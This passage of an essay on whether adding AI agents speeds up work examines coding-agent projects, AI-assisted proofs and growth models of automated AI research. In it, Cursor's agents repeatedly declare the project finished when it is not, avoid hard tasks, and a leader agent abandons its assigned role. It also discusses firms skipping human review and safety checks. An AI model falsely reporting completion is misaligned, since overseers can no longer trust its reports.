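- On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. The new compiler's version came to over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so it calls GCC for this part.

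Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project was close to the limit of the model's abilities. He had given earlier models the same task, and Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program. Using a better model clearly raised the limit, but it's unclear whether running more copies of the same model would have raised it at all.

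### Hundreds of agents and a browser

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, set its agents to build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin reported the first results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026, and in February Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* explained how the system had developed. A single agent had lost track of its task and kept announcing that it had finished. Lin wanted to know whether ten times the computing power would produce ten times as much "meaningful throughput".

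Lin's first team of agents had no leader. The agents recorded in one shared file what each was working on, and an agent had to hold a lock on the file before changing it. Agents kept the lock too long, forgot to release it, or failed while holding it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three, according to the January post, or one to three, according to the February post. Even the throughput of three would mean a parallelization exponent of only 0.37. Lin doesn't explain how he got these figures, but they are the closest any of the projects comes to a measured speedup.

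Better-behaved agents would have had the same trouble, because the lock was a bottleneck even when they used it correctly. If each task needs the lock for a third of its duration, three agents can keep the lock in constant use, and adding a fourth only adds waiting. Carlini's copies also used locks, but each lock covered only one task, so a copy could hold its lock for hours without stopping the others from working on different tasks.

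Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting but not the confusion. The agents still avoided difficult tasks, making small, safe changes and going for long periods without progress. Carlini's copies were also equals but did much better. My best guess is that the tests made the difference, because a failing test gives an agent a definite job, even an unattractive one, and a way to know when it's done.

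The next two designs put somebody in charge.

| Design | How it divided the work | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds | A planner wrote the whole plan, a lead agent gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round | Everyone waited for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change midway |
| One continuous leader | A single agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged it, without fixed rounds | The leader had too many jobs, and would stop assigning tasks, do the work itself or declare the project finished |

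Larger teams lose more time waiting for their slowest worker. Suppose 100 workers each get one task per round, and a round ends when all of them finish. If a task usually takes an hour but 2 percent of tasks take ten, the average task takes under 1.2 hours, but 87 percent of rounds last ten hours because at least one worker has a long task.

In the design that Cursor kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole browser and writes no code. It can assign parts to subplanners, which can divide them again. Workers take single tasks and work on their own copies of the code, without talking to each other or knowing about the larger system. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task one report with the result and any concerns or discoveries. This is a little like Brooks's surgical teams under a system architect, since only a few agents have to consider how the parts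 fit together. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents. Over a week the agents used software tools ten million times, and at their fastest they made about 1,000 commits an hour.

Cursor had to remove two safeguards to reach that rate. One was an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work. At 1,000 commits an hour, an integrator has 3.6 seconds for each commit. If it needs a minute for each, the team can't exceed 60 commits an hour, however many workers it has. Lin found that the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

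The other safeguard was a rule that the code had to be correct before every commit. Under this rule, one agent's typing error can stop all the others. If one commit in 200 breaks the program and the repair takes ten minutes, then on average all the agents have to stop committing for ten minutes once every 200 commits.

| | Original team | Ten times as many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 200 commits | 12 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
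| Time stopped for the repair | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Commits per hour, including stops | 545 | 1,071 |

Ten times as many agents produce only about twice as much. Cursor's agents made the delay worse by leaving their own tasks to fix the error. As a result, many of them were changing the same code at once, as Carlini's copies had done with the kernel.

Cursor therefore let the agents commit code with errors and trusted that another agent would soon fix them. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady, but the code was rarely completely clean. He thinks a release would need a separate version of the code, with an agent regularly taking a snapshot and fixing its errors. Some of the checking would then have to wait for a final step.

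With those queues gone, the disk became the bottleneck, because hundreds of agents were compiling the browser on one machine at the same time. In a later run, the agents split the program into many self-contained packages. They then spent much less time waiting for compilation, and throughput rose several times over. Parnas had recommended modules to help programmers, but here they also reduced the amount of code to recompile.

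None of this shows how good the browser was. The January post reports over a million lines of code in 1,000 files, and the February post says the design "provides linear scaling of token throughput", meaning that more agents process proportionally more text. Neither measures meaningful throughput, which Lin originally asked about. Commits are as doubtful a measure here as in the open-source studies, because agents could make many of them by choosing small, safe changes over hard tasks.

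Lin is fairly open about the browser's weaknesses. Cursor didn't intend anyone outside to use it, and he calls the agents' work "almost entirely runnable". The first version's architecture could not grow into a full browser. Agents spent time on features that few websites use, and they relied on other people's libraries even though the browser was supposed to be built from scratch. Lin mostly blames the instructions, which were vague about priorities and included too little about speed or outside code. Vague instructions do more damage in a large team because hundreds of agents can act on them before anyone notices.

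In another experiment, Cursor used agents to move its own product from one programming framework to another. The move took just over three weeks, added about 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. The result passed early checks but needed careful review. A person who reviewed 500 changed lines an hour would need 918 hours, or about 23 working weeks, to read them all. Several reviewers could share the job, but they would still finish long after the agents.

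### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving a Millennium Prize Problem about them, which is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that a flow can break down even when the outside force acting on the fluid is smooth. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

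OpenAI divided the problem by approach, because there was no list of failing tests to assign to agents. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Versions A and B are claims that the flow stays smooth, and C and D are claims that it can break down. Researchers assigned the two kinds of claim to separate groups of agents and encouraged the groups to try different methods. Agents could send messages within their own group. This is close to the parallel development that Nelson recommended.

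The effort still had an order to it:

1. On September 1 the researchers launched agents on all the open Millennium problems and on some easier ones.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no outside force at all.
3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
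4. After some time, they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on. The group that succeeded had received such a summary.
5. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch, the agents had a proof. Turning it into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours.

The Euler solution can't have arrived much before the fiftieth hour, so the agents that built on it had at most about 38 hours. OpenAI does not say how long the group was at full size, so we can't multiply 10,000 agents by 88 hours and conclude that they did as much work as one agent would in a century. The researchers also switched to a better-trained version of the model during the project, which makes it even harder to credit the result to the number of agents.

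The agents waited mostly for other agents' discoveries. Groups couldn't talk to each other, so they couldn't use another group's idea until the researchers passed it on. Keeping groups apart does have an advantage, because agents who read each other's work early may all settle on the same approach. The researchers let the groups diverge first and exchange ideas afterwards. It is impossible to tell from one run whether they timed the exchange well.

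The agents can't have talked to each other much. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, and the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages in total. Even if every message had gone to a different pair, about 95 percent of the pairs would never have exchanged one, though a message to a group could reach many agents. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 for each message. Presumably most of that was reasoning and calculation that no other agent read.

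OpenAI's account doesn't describe how the successful group divided up the problem, whether it had leaders, how often agents repeated each other's attempts, or how many contributed a step to the final proof. If thousands of agents each proved a small part, the size of the group was essential. If one agent found the decisive idea by building on the work of a few others, a much smaller group might have taken only a little longer, or might have needed luck to succeed. Nearly 100 agents produced the Euler result, which is some reason to doubt that the harder problem needed a hundred times as many.

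Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, chose the target and decided what each group should see. They had begun because of a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumor turned out to be about the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If that happened, a little of the thinking was done before the run began.

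OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. OpenAI may well have paid for a great deal of duplicated work to get an answer within the week, which could be a sensible trade for a company that wanted to be quick.

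### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced two results on November 20, 2026. One was a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with Buckmaster. The other was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and makes a precise prediction about how the prime numbers are distributed.

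Alpöge's description of the work is very different from OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI published on October 6 and ends on November 16. In between, one idea led to another. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem. He then looked for the corresponding setting in the real problem, and once he found it, Claude took the argument much further than he could have. He says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

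According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), the proof, unlike other recent results from AI, appears to have required the expertise of the human guiding it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes the magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI could produce those results in parallel because they were separate problems, but Alpöge had to understand his simplified problem before he could look for its counterpart.

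Still, a timeline shows the order in which ideas came, not that the order was necessary. Another mathematician, or a few hundred agents trying different settings, might have skipped a stage or reached two at once. The account also doesn't establish that Claude's part was a single chain of thought, because one session with Claude can involve many agents.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* covers an earlier result in the same area of mathematics. It is the annotated transcript of a Claude sub-agent that worked for 3 hours and 34 minutes in August 2026, as part of a larger run. Another copy of Claude had told it to develop a particular idea for limiting where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. The sub-agent found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. Other agents could have explored other ideas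 meanwhile, but a second agent could hardly have started on the new approach before the first had found out why the old one failed.

Checking the Riemann proof was quick by comparison. Alpöge published it in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof within a day, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Different computers can check different parts of a Lean proof, and the checking doesn't depend on how anyone thought of it.

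Understanding the proof will take much longer. Claude wrote a version in ordinary language, but it came to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it unreadable. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, since they "move only at biological speeds". Ten thousand mathematicians could divide up the pages and read 25 each in a day or two, but none of them would then know why the proof works.

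## Does running AI faster escape the limit on adding copies?

The mathematicians who want to understand Claude's proof can't think any faster, so they can only divide the pages among themselves. A company that runs AI models can use its chips either to run more copies of a model or to make each copy faster. Making each copy faster raises its serial speed, which is how fast a single worker gets through steps that must follow one another. Those steps then take less time, which adding workers can't achieve.

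### More copies or faster ones

Take the earlier job with 1,000 hours of work and a 100-hour chain.

| Workers | Finishing time (hours) |
|---|---|
| 1 at normal speed | 1,000 |
| 50 at normal speed | 100 to 118 |
| 1 at 50 times normal speed | 20 |
| 50 at 50 times normal speed | 2 to 2.4 |

Fifty ordinary workers still have to wait for the chain. The single fast worker does each hour of the job in 72 seconds, including the hours in the chain, and has no colleagues to coordinate with. In general, if a job takes W hours of work and its chain takes D hours, n workers at v times normal speed need at least W/(nv) hours for the work and at least D/v hours for the chain. Adding workers reduces only the first number, while raising their speed reduces both. This is why faster chips solved the LCS35 puzzle early, though a room full of ordinary computers would not have.

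*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, estimates how much extra copies and faster thinking would each speed up progress at an AI company that has automated its research. The scenario replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The paper sets the parallelization exponent λ at 0.6, so 30 copies do as much as one researcher working at 7.7 times normal speed, while thinking 30 times as fast gives the full 30-fold gain. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and the model holds the number of chips fixed, so it takes the square root of both gains. The extra copies then speed up progress 2.8 times and the faster thinking 5.5 times, or about 15 times together.

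Forethought also used surveys and other people's estimates. Five AI researchers gave answers that implied a tenfold speedup in software progress when asked about it directly, and a 28-fold speedup when asked about each source of speedup separately. Forethought settled on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

### How fast models write and act

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project gives a rough idea of current speeds. Its agents produced about 130 billion tokens in at most 88 hours. If 10,000 of them were running the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens a second. If the group was that large only for the last 38 hours, and did nearly all its writing then, each wrote about 95 tokens a second. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word and people talk at about 150 words a minute, so the agents wrote something like 12 to 28 times as fast as a person talks, and they worked through the night.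 This doesn't measure thinking speed, since a model may need more or fewer words than a person to reach the same conclusion.

Agents act much more slowly than they write. Cursor's agents used software tools ten million times during a week of work on the browser. If 500 agents were running on average, each used a tool about once every 30 seconds, a pace a busy programmer could match. A program takes as long to compile for an agent as for a person.

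An operator with a fixed set of chips has to trade the speed of each copy against the number of copies. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many copies at once. Suppose each reading takes 20 milliseconds, so a copy running alone writes 50 tokens a second. If producing one token for each of 100 copies takes 25 milliseconds, each copy writes 40 tokens a second, and the group writes 4,000. Shutting down 99 of the copies would make the remaining one 25 percent faster but cut total output from 4,000 tokens a second to 50.

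The operator could speed up a copy much more by dividing the weights among more chips, so that each chip has less to read. But the chips then have to exchange results for every layer of the model, and the layers must run in order. At some point, adding chips saves hardly any time, so the limit on parallel work also applies within a single copy.

Better software is also likely to increase the number of copies more than their speed. Forethought cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk. He thought a company might use a millionfold increase in effective computing power to run 1,000 times as many copies, each more capable but only four times as fast.

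### Slow corporations

In 2025, Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland proposed thinking about speed by imagining slower companies. Their thought experiment compares three AI companies with the same total computing power.

| | Staff | Quality of staff | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | No better than today's median | One week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | Like a leading AI company | About a year |
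| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | All as good as the best people | About 50 years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. That speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock.

The argument starts from SlowCorp, which most people would expect to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp achieves in a year, perhaps a tenth as much. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large an improvement, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and the post's best guess was about twentyfold. Anyone who expects a smaller effect has to explain why losing speed would matter so much more than gaining it. It would be odd if today's researchers happened to work at just the speed beyond which more speed stops mattering. Imaginary aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people could wrongly assume the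 same about themselves.

One reader gave a good reason for the asymmetry, which is that AI companies have developed their methods around the staff and computers they have. SlowCorp could not finish a normal training run, because those take longer than a week. In a world where researchers had always been that slow, companies would have designed training runs that finish in a day and automated many of the choices people now make. SlowCorp would then do better, and the argument would imply a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. But nobody has a clear idea of what that world would look like, so it's hard to say how much smaller.

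Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. With a λ of 0.4, multiplying the number of workers by 50 is equivalent to making the original ones 4.8 times as fast, much less than the 50-fold speedup they gain directly. Another reader worried that 1,000 AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times. Such duplication would reduce the benefit of the 200,000 copies, but not the gain from speed.

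### How little we know about λ

Forecasters argued about λ under one of Greenblatt's posts. One gave a median of 0.4 and mentioned that another researcher saw evidence for values as low as 0.2. A second participant found both numbers implausible if they apply all the way down to a single person, since a thousand researchers would then be worth one working 16 times as fast at 0.4, and only four times as fast at 0.2. For adding researchers to an already large group, he preferred about 0.55 but found 0.4 plausible too. It later emerged that the two might have meant different things by λ. The second participant was comparing extra people with extra speed, while the first may also have included the shortage of computing power.

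The usual data can't settle this. Economists observe how fast the number of researchers grows and how fast technology improves, but progress can fall short either because researchers get in each other's way or because ideas become harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the standard formula for steady growth, in which technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. λ is lower when researchers get in each other's way more, and β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. Economists can therefore estimate only the ratio from these data, not λ and β separately.

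Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 1 percent. A λ of 0.4 with a β of 1.6 fits these figures exactly, and so does a λ of 0.75 with a β of 3. If the number of researchers then suddenly rose 30-fold, progress would speed up 3.9 times with the first pair but 12.8 times with the second.

λ may not have a single right value. The same paper suggests that a growing population of AI researchers might start with the tasks that are easiest to share out, so λ would fall as the population grew. Forethought's 0.6 is therefore a reasonable guess that lies between other guesses.

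### Experiments and training runs

Making a worker faster doesn't speed up everything the worker waits for. Suppose 20 hours of the 100-hour chain are tests that take as long for an AI as for a person. Fifty workers, each 50 times as fast, could finish the original job in about two hours, but with these tests they need at least 21.6 hours, 20 for the tests and 1.6 for the other 80 hours of the chain. Faster workers could shorten only the 1.6 hours, so the total can't fall below 20.

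*The Novelty Bottleneck* uses Amdahl's law to estimate how much AI could speed up science. If 90 percent of scientific work is routine and 10 percent is a sequence of new insights, adding agents can speed up the whole by at most ten times. The paper says this fits the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. But the 10 percent is an assumption, and the limit holds only if insights come at human speed. If AI systems produced insights 50 times as fast, the limit would rise to 500 times, though experiments would probably become the bottleneck long before science sped up that much.

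*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A company can add artificial researchers much faster than a university can train human ones, but the artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data. Whether more computing power speeds up that work depends on the field. A physicist may be able to simulate an experiment, while a doctor testing a drug still has to wait to see how patients respond.

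AI research needs few physical experiments, but it does need training runs, which can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Suppose each new model takes three months of research followed by three months of training. Making the researchers 50 times as fast cuts the total from six months to about three months and two days. Speeding them up further would save at most those two days.

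Chan and colleagues mention two ways companies can avoid some of the wait. They can keep improving the same model after its main training run, and they can find more efficient training methods that get a new model to a given ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes like training runs would hold back automated research.

Experiments also use chips that could otherwise run more copies of the AI. In interviews that Forethought cites, AI researchers estimated that they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That loss is surprisingly small, and if the estimate is right, many of the chips could run extra copies instead. But Chan and colleagues cite work showing that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers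 can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how far they can rely on that.

### People who have to check the work

The best data on human review come from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). It covers 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 and uses records of about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings. Because the companies adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare recent adopters with companies that had not yet adopted them.

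| Measure of code written | Change with AI assistants | Change with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (code submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |

With agents, all three increases were statistically significant, but with assistants, which suggest code as a person types, only the increase in commits was. The companies did not clearly finish more software. Completed tasks and projects rose slightly, by amounts that chance could explain, and Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12 percent with agents. The tasks don't seem to have become bigger either.

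They attribute the loss to code review. After companies adopted agents, the extra code made more work for the people checking it. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Some of the gain would have disappeared even if review had not slowed down. By Brooks's rule of thumb, writing code takes a sixth of the schedule, so writing it 30 percent faster raises output by only 4 percent, which is well within the range Chen and Stratton couldn't rule out. The good evidence of a new bottleneck is therefore the slower reviews rather than the missing output alone. Their data also end in March 2026, and better models may write code that needs less correction.

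*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a similar problem among several research teams in a short sprint. AI produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Researchers also found it harder to understand what their colleagues were doing, because they worked with AI in private sessions. The evidence is the teams' reflections, logs and other records from that one sprint, and the paper presents both patterns as ideas to test.

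A company can remove the delay from human review by letting AI systems review each other's work, or by skipping some of the checks, as Cursor did with its browser. Forethought assumes in its forecast that nobody pauses to understand new developments or to check that they are safe. Chan and colleagues warn that people who are less involved in AI research could lose the chance, and eventually the expertise, to find and fix problems. A company can skip human review but not training runs, though it may badly need the understanding and safety checks that review provides.

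### Research that speeds itself up

Faster progress in AI could lead to more and better AI researchers, who would speed up progress again. Most models of this process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains it:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it is rising, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. With a fixed number of people, growth slows down because ideas get harder to find. But if AI does the research, and A measures how efficiently it uses its chips, then L is the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Substituting CA for L gives

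Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement adds enough researchers to make the next one come sooner. In the equation, A then reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The model would stop being accurate first, perhaps after a very large rise in capability.

Forethought's version includes the chips for experiments and an upper limit on how efficient software can become. Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that full automation would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. It warns readers not to rely much on the specific numbers.

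*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research at once. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of the work in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that conclusion if automation spreads quickly enough, but the bottlenecks considered are tasks that machines can't do yet, not limits on how many machines can usefully work at once.

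Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r, the returns to research effort, for three areas of AI research. Progress accelerates after full automation if r is above 1, and the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Tom Davidson, who works at Forethought, also co-wrote that paper, so the three sources are not independent.

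All three allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but like other standard growth models, they assume that each doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion.

### Trammell's ceiling

The economist Philip Trammell rejected that assumption in July 2026. If a company doubles its workers, machines and land, it can at least repeat what it already does and make twice as many goods. Doubling the resources for research doesn't guarantee twice as much useful research, because a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

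Trammell therefore adds a second limit to the usual models. Effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment available or the "parallelization technology" needed to use them together. In symbols, if R is the available research input and P is the most that current methods can put to use at once, the effective input is

min(R, P)

When R is below P, the usual model applies. Once R exceeds P, adding researchers achieves nothing until P rises. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has mostly kept up, so the number of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. That would explain why historical data show so little sign of a ceiling. It also makes those data a poor guide to a period when the number of researchers suddenly surges.

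He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the usual result survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

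Forethought's median values show how much could depend on this. With those values, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 23 percent, but each doubling of software quality makes the next one 19 percent harder. The table assumes the company already has more copies than it can use, so only a higher ceiling on usable copies helps. It leaves out Forethought's upper limit on software.

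| Rise in the ceiling each time software doubles | Pace of the next doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5% faster | Acceleration, as in the usual model |
| 90% | 2% faster | Slower acceleration |
| 78% | Unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| 40% | 7% slower | Growth slows |
| 0% | 16% slower | Growth slows sharply |

On these numbers, the acceleration disappears if the ceiling rises by 78 percent instead of doubling. If r were 1.9 instead of Forethought's 1.2, a rise of 44 percent would be enough to keep growth steady. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, so we don't know which row of the table is right.

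Trammell gives two reasons why companies can't run everything in parallel. First, training runs and experiments include steps that must happen one after another, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any of them shorter, though faster chips could. Second, the researchers have to make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. They also couldn't try every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions, far too many to store.

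He expects the switch from people to AI to raise the ceiling a lot, because new copies need little ramp-up and can easily share their work. But a company gets that gain only once. If the number of copies keeps growing quickly, it may eventually pass the higher ceiling, and progress will then depend on finding better ways to use the copies together.

The limit is lower when copies think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. He calls the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation, but expects further training to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

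*AReaL-RSI* (2026) gives some early evidence on tools for working together. Teams of four agents, using either GPT-6 Astra or the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, tried to speed up small programs that run on AI chips. In some teams the agents worked independently, in others they shared their experience, and in others they shared it and also had specialized roles. Sharing with roles beat independent work in all seven cases where the agents produced a working program, cutting running time by 2 to 27 percent. Sharing alone helped Astra on all four tasks but made Luna's results worse on two of three.

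So better organization can get more from the same number of agents, and a method that helps one model may hurt another. The experiment always used four agents, so it can't show whether good organization lets a larger group work usefully.

### An experiment on the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Researchers could see at what group size the agents start duplicating work or getting in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools change that size. Every group would start from the same place, which would help separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

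His example problem is how to train NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. People already compete at this in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. By April 2026, the organizers had credited four recent improvements to AI agents.

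For example, if ten agents took three days to reach a record that 100 agents reached in one, λ would be 0.48 over that range. The contest's long history could also help, because improvements that work separately could have been found in any order, or all at once, while those that depend on earlier ones probably had to come in sequence.

But a small model trains quickly, so the agents would spend much less time waiting than they would with a frontier model. We would learn more from the speedrun about coordination and duplicated effort than about the serial depth of large training runs.

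### The time to go around the loop

Ord found another limit in the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. An AI system can help with the next round only after somebody has finished building it, whereas the equations above assume that every tiny improvement helps immediately. Audio feedback also grows in rounds. If a microphone is 30 meters from its speaker, each round lasts about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel between them, while for AI each round may last months.

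A singularity is impossible if the generation time never falls below some minimum, however much better each new system is. Only finitely many generations fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. But even small improvements can produce a singularity if the generations shorten quickly enough. Suppose the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years.

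More copies shorten a round only by dividing the work within it. Running them faster also shortens the thinking that can't be divided, but training runs and chip factories still limit how short a round can be until somebody finds a way to speed those up. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that companies could reduce the generation time to nearly zero.

His result still allows faster-than-exponential growth with a fixed generation time of three months, if the improvement factor rises with each generation. A thousandfold rise in AI capabilities in a year would be just as hard to cope with, even if capabilities never reached infinity. The finding matters more for the timelines produced by continuous models, such as Davidson and colleagues' six years.

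### Smarter instead of faster

In the models discussed so far, researchers become more numerous or faster, but not smarter. Ord points out that such models describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Actual AI research would increase both the amount of labour and the researchers' intelligence.

One reader of Forethought's paper objected that, a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might have ideas in a month that no number of human researchers could have reached in the same time. A mind that had read and understood the whole internet would easily make some discoveries that had been nearly impossible for everyone before it, so past data on how much adding people helped would be a bad guide to what it could do.

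The paper's author replied that the model does account for smarter researchers, by converting them into additional copies. For example, if a somewhat better researcher is worth three ordinary ones, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times faster, then each further improvement of that size makes it 1.5 times faster again. He conceded that no number of ordinary people could replace a genius. But the model also makes the unrealistic assumption that adding copies helps without limit, and he hoped the two errors would roughly cancel out.

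That is a fair defense of a rough forecast, but it makes the forecast hard to compare with Trammell's. If most of the "copies" in Forethought's model represent better thinking, a ceiling on the number of copies may not limit them. Trammell agrees that his ceiling applies to only one of the ways AI could speed up research, and lists smarter models as another.

The value of a smarter researcher is also uncertain. Forethought's median values imply that training a model with ten times the effective computing power makes research four times as fast. When the author recalculated this from a survey of AI company staff and one of Greenblatt's estimates, he got 2.2 times as fast. METR (2026), summarizing a paper by two of its researchers and seven other economists, likewise considers the most uncertain link in the loop to be the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

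More copies and smarter ones may both be necessary. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency gains act like population growth because they let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Without those gains, the number of AI researchers is fixed, and a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth. If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, people limit progress because they still have to do whatever the AI can't.

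Greater intelligence can also shorten a chain by reducing the number of steps, which speed can't do. In the earlier example, an engine needs 50 rounds of design, each with two days of thinking and five days of testing, so the project takes 350 days. A designer who thinks 50 times as fast still has to wait for every test and finishes in 252 days. A designer who thinks at normal speed but makes better choices might need only ten rounds and would then finish in 70 days.
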